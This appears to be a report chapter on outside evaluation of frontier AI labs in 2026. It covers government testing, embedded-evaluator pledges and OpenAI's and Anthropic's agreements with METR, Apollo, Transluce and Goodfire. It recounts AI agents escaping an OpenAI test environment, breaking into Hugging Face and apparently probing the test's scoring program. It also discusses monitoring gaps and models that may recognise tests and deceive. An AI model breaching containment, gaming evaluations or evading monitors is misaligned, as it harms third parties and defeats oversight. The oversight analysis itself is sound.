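### Should the government do the testing itself?

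Government testers avoid some of these problems. They do not depend on developers' fees, and they can work with classified information about real attacks. A national institute that worked with every major developer could compare their models under the same conditions, which a firm hired by one company cannot easily do. If a law also let the government demand access and suspend a model, the government could act on a bad result.

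The executive order provides the classified expertise but not the legal power, so a developer that disliked the NSA's conclusions could stop volunteering. The government's testers would face a problem similar to METR's, since they could lose early access to the next model if they wrote a frank report.

Government testers also have conflicts of interest. The order that creates the cyber tests commits the administration to promoting innovation and "global AI dominance", and the armed forces want to use the same models. Officials could therefore be unhappy with a finding that delayed an American release, even if it was accurate. The calls that reportedly preceded the weaker order suggest that the industry can influence the government without hiring its testers.

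Secrecy makes such influence hard to detect. Publishing the NSA's tests could help attackers, but a classified benchmark can contain mistakes, as FrontierMath did. The order does not require anyone outside the government to review the NSA's questions or its threshold. Cleared specialists from another agency could review them without making the tests public.

Governments may also have too few staff, as the Food and Drug Administration did for testing medical AI. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a government could concentrate on tests that need secret information and leave the rest to private evaluators.

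The FRONTIER Act divides the work in a similar way, with private verifiers making assessments and officials who license the verifiers and can stop a model. Careless verifiers could lose their licenses, and developers could have a model stopped if a verifier found a serious danger. If developers could still choose among the licensed verifiers, however, the under secretary would need to watch for those that never found anything wrong.

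## Outside assessors inside the laboratories, July to December 2026

Lawmakers wrote the audit rules of 2026 so that somebody would catch a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. Between July 11 and 13 of that year, AI agents escaped their test environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data.

Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems on July 16. OpenAI, which was running the test, concluded four days later, on July 20, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August report on the incident.

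### Developer or contractor

OpenAI had trained the agents and was testing them itself, so there was little doubt that it was responsible for them. Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer hires someone else to do the testing. Meta and Google disclosed intrusions that happened during tests by Irregular, a contractor.

A developer knows from earlier tests what its model can do, and it chooses the contractor that will test it. The contractor typically builds the test environment, controls its connections to the outside world and watches the run. The developer would deserve most of the blame for an intrusion into someone else's computers if it had understated the model's abilities, and the contractor would deserve more of it if it had left a connection open. The two companies might also never have agreed who would watch the model overnight. To tell these cases apart, an investigator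 would need the contract and both companies' records, which the owner of the computers does not have.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, offers little help, because none of the main requirements SecureBio lists covers damage to bystanders. A court may settle some of these questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, which no outside evaluator can do. The case won't settle how a developer and a contractor should share blame, because it concerns only the developer.

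### Six days on site

OpenAI chose the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face case. They were two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, whom CNBC (2026) describes as a contractor. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. According to Mother Jones, the team at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days.

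The three researchers had far too much material to review themselves. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. If the researchers had divided the items between them and read for six eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds for each. The report acknowledges that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability it calls significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these tools often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together.

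This affects some findings more than others. A person can confirm a specific event by opening the relevant record. It is harder to confirm that something never happened, because a tool that leaves out details may leave out the one exception. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. That may well be right, but it depends on reading many messages, and a few overlooked ones could change the conclusion, though they would hardly change the count of agents.

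METR had published its own criteria for a thorough outside investigation of such behaviour on July 28, about a month before the report came out. They covered the questions an investigation should answer and the access it might require. With a fixed list of questions, an investigator can at least show which ones it couldn't answer. But OpenAI still decided how many days the team got and whether it could come back.

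### A pilot of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI hosted a second exercise at about the same time. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examining the company's internal systems from July 21 to August 11. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents.

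OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22, more than ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers would therefore have had trouble telling whether the evaluators had left something out for brevity or OpenAI had removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

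### The September pledges

On September 12 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow frontier development. As a first step, he proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The White House Accord later that month contained a looser promise to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

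Outside testing before a release was already common. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's practice back to GPT-4 and describes a broad set of outside tests for GPT-5, including tests of hacking and deception. The evaluators worked on early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this was no longer enough. Outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before customers see it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and how staff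 respond to a warning. An evaluator who is sent a copy of the model learns almost nothing about these procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

Apollo had already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it was recommending work it hoped to do. The Hugging Face case still supports Apollo's main point, because a test just before release cannot prevent an attack that happens months earlier.

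The day after that post, Apollo Research published its own conditions in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The document proposes that a developer state specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to confirm or disprove them and report publicly on the results. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

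"Employee-like" access is a loose standard because employees have different levels of access. A new engineer may see one project, while a senior member of a risk team can read most of the company's test results and ask anyone about them. Two companies could therefore offer very different access and both claim to have kept the promise.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic first announced an evaluator that it pays. In September it said that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reported that Anthropic funds the work directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

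METR followed on October 15, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives more of the terms. Six METR employees have company computers and desks, and can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

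Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The company withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the six apart from its other researchers, including those working with Anthropic on different projects.

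The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR reported that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a small non-profit that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, as Mercor was. Having assessors work on the developer's own machines reduces this danger, but it also lets the developer see much of what they do.

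Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- At the third, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish. METR is at this level.

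SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it wider access and publication rights afterwards. Needing Anthropic's approval to publish fits awkwardly with SecureBio's own rule that no developer may remove a result because it is unfavourable. The arrangement is consistent with that rule if Anthropic uses its approval only to protect dangerous details and secrets, but readers have to trust that it does.

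These rights came out of negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told the agency that Anthropic had recently become more open. On October 14, the day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits and redactions.

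Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that banking regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep the team.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison with bank examiners because Anthropic has too few assessors. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and thinks Anthropic should add assessors as its models improve. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight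 people had asked for.

Some arithmetic supports Krell. Suppose an assessor reads 3,000 transcripts of a model's work, drawn at random from 10 million, and finds no attempt to deceive anyone. If a share p of all the transcripts contained such an attempt, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the assessor can be fairly confident that the true share is below that, but the 10 million could still contain up to about 10,000 transcripts with such an attempt. Assessors can do better than random sampling by using software to pick out suspicious transcripts, but then they depend on the software, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

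Six people can still do a lot on a question that doesn't require reading everything. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published the assessment that challenged Anthropic's view of its own automated research.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. The company had not yet signed its agreements with outside assessors at the time. A spokesperson said the three had violated policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

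All three had worked on safety, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The two accounts could both be partly true, because telling an evaluator something can also break a rule on handling confidential information. Deciding between them would require seeing the messages and knowing how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

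Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make the remaining staff more careful. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and his description is second-hand. But the concern matters especially for embedded assessment, which depends on employees being willing to point out what the documents leave out. Private interviews, which METR had asked for, would help only if employees trusted them to stay private.

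### The four agreements of November 16

On November 16 OpenAI announced a first phase of assessments with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR study whether models act against their developers' wishes. Transluce, a non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms. Some of the others remain unclear.

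| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward? | What do a model's internal calculations reveal during training? |
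| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff approval | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI must approve each person | Unclear |
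| Payment | Unclear | METR takes no fees from developers | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |
| Talks with employees | Confidential subjects only with authorised staff | Unclear | Only with pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
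| Publication | Two public reports | Findings, after redaction | A report on released models only | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Appeal | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | Unclear |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones. It matters to these assessors because a model can learn to earn the reward in ways its developer did not intend.

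METR has the most freedom within its subject. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments on the chosen run, according to OpenAI's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces at length. But OpenAI limited the first phase to that run, and a footnote acknowledges that the work will be less extensive than METR proposed in October. Mother Jones noted that METR's proposal called for assessors to have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would normally have. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

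Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, since it will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it would still be awkward for the company to judge a client that might buy it. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides less of a check on OpenAI than Apollo's assignment does.

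### Attestation and the right to disclose limits

Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what employees say in conversations unless Apollo can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two days in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it could ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, and explain how this limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn that the monitoring system had been off.

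There are good reasons for such a rule. An employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company takes a greater risk when it formally attests to a false statement than when one of its engineers says something wrong in conversation. Financial auditors also obtain signed statements from managers, but use them to supplement their own evidence. The rule becomes a problem when the assessor cannot get any other evidence, because the company being assessed then decides whether an unwelcome fact can be published.

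The right to disclose limits on their work is the assessors' main protection, and the July pilot lacked part of it. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1. Publishing refusals gives developers some reason to refuse fewer requests.

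Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report could mislead readers even without redactions. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in the released models but missed it in an internal one, the public report would include only the success. The unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI describes as independent. The committee also hears disagreements about access and redaction, and Transluce can approach it directly. Like an audit committee in US accounting, it could put pressure on the company's managers, but the public would have to rely on it to do so.

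Transluce takes no fee, but a harsh report in January could still make it harder to negotiate its next assessment with OpenAI. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

### Do the agreements keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. As one of the four signatories, it has no obvious reason to play down what it received. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion about the whole programme. He was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible organisations to study important questions, but he did not think this met Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI did not mention the September pledge and presented the agreements as part of its duties under the White House Accord, which asks for less than the pledge.

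Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assignments were narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If staff outside the approved list contact Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help assessors by pointing out what they have failed to consider. Korbak wrote that assessors hired for one specific job cannot achieve the purpose of embedded auditing, and he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

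Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's control over much of what the assessors investigate and to the different terms it had given each of them. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies those claims. Its point about the terms is still useful, because an organisation negotiating alone can't easily insist on a right that another has already given up. METR's October proposal could have served as a common minimum if all four assessors had refused to accept less.

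OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and attestation lets them use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking important safety claims.

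Four teams with defined questions may learn more in a few weeks than general visitors who can open any document but don't know where to look. A defined question also makes it easier to tell afterwards whether the assessor answered it. But defined questions are poorly suited to finding a problem that nobody at OpenAI has thought of, and OpenAI had taken a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The access is valuable, and more than most outsiders had before, but it isn't what Altman promised, because OpenAI restricts whom some assessors may talk to and selects much of the evidence.

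Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer, mainly because Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the assessors and METR chooses more of what it reads. But METR is the only one of Anthropic's evaluators with those terms, and it too cannot see the models' architecture.

### Apollo and OpenAI disagree in public

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained about the access, writing that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) identifies that part as reinforcement learning. Outside experts thought the restriction would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models pursue their developers' goals.

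Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while discussions continued. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest such training run to date, as well as transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

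The dispute makes more sense in light of the four claims that Apollo agreed to check:

1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one training run could disprove the first claim by showing a single clear case of rewarded deception, but they could not confirm it, because a different stage of training might have encouraged deception. The third claim is about what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them, and records from a training run would provide little evidence about that. To check the second and fourth claims, Apollo would have to test several models and the systems that monitor them.

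Chen may have a partial answer to this. OpenAI divided the assessment into two stages, and Apollo planned one report on training and another on the remaining subjects. If the single run is only the start of the first stage, Apollo could examine internal use later. But Meinke's complaint was about the full scope of the work. Infobae reported that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. OpenAI has also not said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell how much of the disagreement is about timing.

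Nightingale took Apollo's side in a memo, arguing that OpenAI had given Apollo less access than it announced in November, and too little to check the four claims. In Nightingale's view, even the announced access was less than Altman had promised. Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo knew some of the risk when it signed. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it had said earlier that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

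OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended the company's record, saying it had acted on safety and "not just talked about what we would do". The other three assessors did not comment.

Readers of a report with no conclusion would still learn which claims OpenAI had not allowed anyone to check, but they could easily mistake it for a clean report. Faisal notes that OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight partly by saying that organisations like Apollo can do the checking. But OpenAI also supports the part of the FRONTIER Act that would create licensed verifiers, whose reports would go to the government. In the present pilot, Apollo's only recourse when talks stalled was to complain in public.

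The talks were continuing in December, and neither side had given a date for Apollo's final report. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027.
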